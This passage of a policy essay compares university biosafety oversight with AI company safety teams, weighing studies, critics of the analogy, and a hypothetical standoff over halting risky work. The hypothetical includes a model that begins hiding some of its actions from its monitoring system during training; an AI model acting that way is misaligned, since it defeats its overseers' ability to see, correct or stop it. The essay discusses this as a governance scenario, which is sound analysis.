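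The most detailed comparison is *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It examines what AI regulators could learn from the Federal Select Agent Program. By 2016 the program had suspended or revoked the registrations of about 10 institutions, when about 300 were registered. By late 2021 it had also prevented about 10 experiments it considered potentially hazardous. Anderson-Samways and Acharya thought AI needed a similar licence for research itself, because a model can become dangerous during training, before there is a product to regulate.

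They also found a serious weakness in the programme, which works from a list of known pathogens and so deals poorly with new ones that scientists might engineer. They preferred Canada's system, which keeps a list but also makes laboratories assess the risks of work that could create a more dangerous pathogen. A list of dangerous AI models would presumably go out of date even faster. They doubted that a government could hire enough AI experts to inspect companies, since industry pays much more.

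The study's evidence that the programme works comes partly from interviews with three former CDC officials who had worked on it and might be expected to think well of it. The study also doesn't examine the separate claim that a licence gives a safety officer more influence over a star researcher, though this is plausible given how worried Texas A&M was about its suspension.

Joe Borelli, a former New York City politician, made a looser comparison in *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He blamed ambitious experts and weak safeguards in both fields, and wanted to require companies to report AI incidents. But he treated gain-of-function research as the cause of the Covid-19 pandemic, which nobody has established, and he didn't discuss how research institutions or AI companies treat their safety staff.

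### Critics of the comparison

David Manheim argued in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the differences between the two risks matter more than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which scientists understand increasingly well, whereas AI could cause harm through computers, infrastructure, politics and much else. Biology also has established standards and organizations that receive reports of disease. Manheim thought AI had neither, though California has since required large developers to report serious incidents.

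One commenter replied that counting similarities and differences can't show whether an analogy is good in general, and that a difference matters only if it undermines the particular point the analogy is used to make. This seems right. For example, the number of ways AI could attack society has little bearing on whether a dean will support a biosafety officer.

One difference Manheim identifies is that laboratory researchers generally agree with safety precautions because they could catch the disease if they are careless. A researcher who skips a test on an AI model faces no comparable personal danger, so an AI safety team may have to rely more on formal authority than a biosafety officer does.

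The virologist Angela Rasmussen objected that the comparison was unfair to virologists. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026), she retold the year's AI incidents as a story about laboratories whose viruses kept escaping and infecting competitors and governments, and the public soon demanded outside oversight. She wrote that institutions, local and federal authorities, and sometimes international bodies all regulate real virology, and that virologists are not allowed to take catastrophic risks.

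Her point about the rules is a good one. If star professors sometimes get their way despite several layers of regulation, star researchers at a company with fewer layers should find it easier. But she describes what the rules require, and institutions haven't always complied. Edward Hammond found dormant committees, and Texas A&M didn't report infections.

### Differences that affect who wins

A company has more formal power over its star researchers than a university does, because tenure makes a professor hard to dismiss, while a chief executive can dismiss or overrule an AI researcher at once. A star who resists the company has leverage but no formal protection. Tenure also protects some of the people who review experiments, since a tenured professor on an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) can vote against a colleague without risking their own job. OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026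 reminded AI safety staff that they have no such protection.

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable a company can build, is much harder to give up than a university's risky experiment. The experiment is usually one project among hundreds, while the model is the company's business or the basis of its next few products. AI companies can stop less important work fairly easily. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, reports that Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026, after an incident similar to OpenAI's. This is closer to closing one laboratory than to abandoning the next model.

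A laboratory's main funder is usually outside the university and doesn't need any one experiment to succeed, while an AI company gets its money from investors and customers, who mostly want the next model. Paul Berg, who helped organise the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of recombinant DNA, noted that most scientists doing that research in the 1970s worked in public institutions and so could meet and speak freely, whereas most AI scientists work for private companies (Quartz, *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*).

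An outside funder isn't necessarily neutral, however. Because NIH oversees research it also pays for, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends that the people who enforce rules on dangerous biological data neither be hostile to scientists nor fund them. NIH's threat to withhold money still gives it more leverage than an AI safety team has, but universities don't offer AI companies a model of independent oversight.

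Few biosafety officers are star researchers, but some AI safety staff are. Star researchers outside the safety team may also take its side. By the end of August 2026, 1,370 employees of AI companies had signed July's open letter on pacing, according to Borelli. In October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at their companies.

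The argument's first step, that institutions give way to people they depend on, also implies that an AI company would give way to a star researcher who refuses to continue a dangerous training run. A safety team could then win an expensive dispute without more formal authority, provided enough of the people the company needs agree with it. It would lose that advantage if they changed their minds or left.

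### Two researchers who refuse to stop

Suppose a principal investigator (PI) whose grants bring in $10 million a year is studying an altered virus. The biosafety officer learns that the virus spreads between animals more easily than the committee expected and asks the PI to stop, but the PI refuses. At an AI company, a research lead is halfway through a training run when a safety researcher finds that the model has begun hiding some of its actions from the monitoring system. The safety researcher asks for a halt, and the lead also refuses.

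At first, neither the university's president nor the company's chief executive has taken sides, no law requires a stop, and no rival is close. Neither of the two safety staff can order the work to stop, so each has to persuade someone more senior while it continues. The company is under more pressure to keep going. If its run costs $1 billion and lasts 100 days, each day of delay could waste up to $10 million of computing, as much as the PI's grants bring in over a year.

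**When the leader supports the safety staff,** that support is more effective at a company than at a university. The chief executive can cut off the lead's access and have someone else end the run that day. The university president can lock the PI out of the laboratory, but would find it much harder to dismiss a tenured professor, who might appeal or take the grants elsewhere.

Opposition from senior leadership also weakens a safety researcher at an AI company more than it weakens a biosafety officer. If the university president sides with the PI, the officer can still ask the IBC to suspend its approval, and the university would put its NIH funding at risk by ignoring the committee. A safety researcher whose chief executive sides with the lead may be able to appeal only to the board, which can stop the run only if it finds out in time and is willing to intervene.

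If a law requires a halt and both leaders are again neutral, the officer will probably win, because the university would lose far more than $10 million if a regulator closed its other laboratories.

The company's decision depends more on the size of the penalty. On the same figures, a 50-day halt would cost it $500 million. If the fine were $600 million, halting would be cheaper only if the chance of having to pay were above about 83%. The power to withdraw the company's permission to train models would be a much stronger deterrent, though a regulator might hesitate to close a whole company even if it would readily suspend one university's work on pathogens. Few such duties exist so far. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that most risk management at frontier AI companies was still voluntary, according to Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes*.

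Without the law, a rival laboratory close behind would still leave the officer's position about the same. If the rival publishes first, the PI loses the credit but the university loses very little, so the president has hardly any new reason to side with the PI.

At the company, the chief executive could lose customers and investors to a rival only a month behind. The lead can threaten to join the rival, and the LessWrong essay warned that researchers who disagree with a pause may do that. The chief executive can also argue, perhaps sincerely, that the rival will soon train an equally dangerous model, so a halt would only change who owns it. A chief executive who was neutral may now want the run to continue, and the safety researcher will probably lose the dispute.

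A law that applied to both companies would weaken the argument about the rival and give the lead fewer places to go, but one that applied only to the first company would give the lead another reason to leave.
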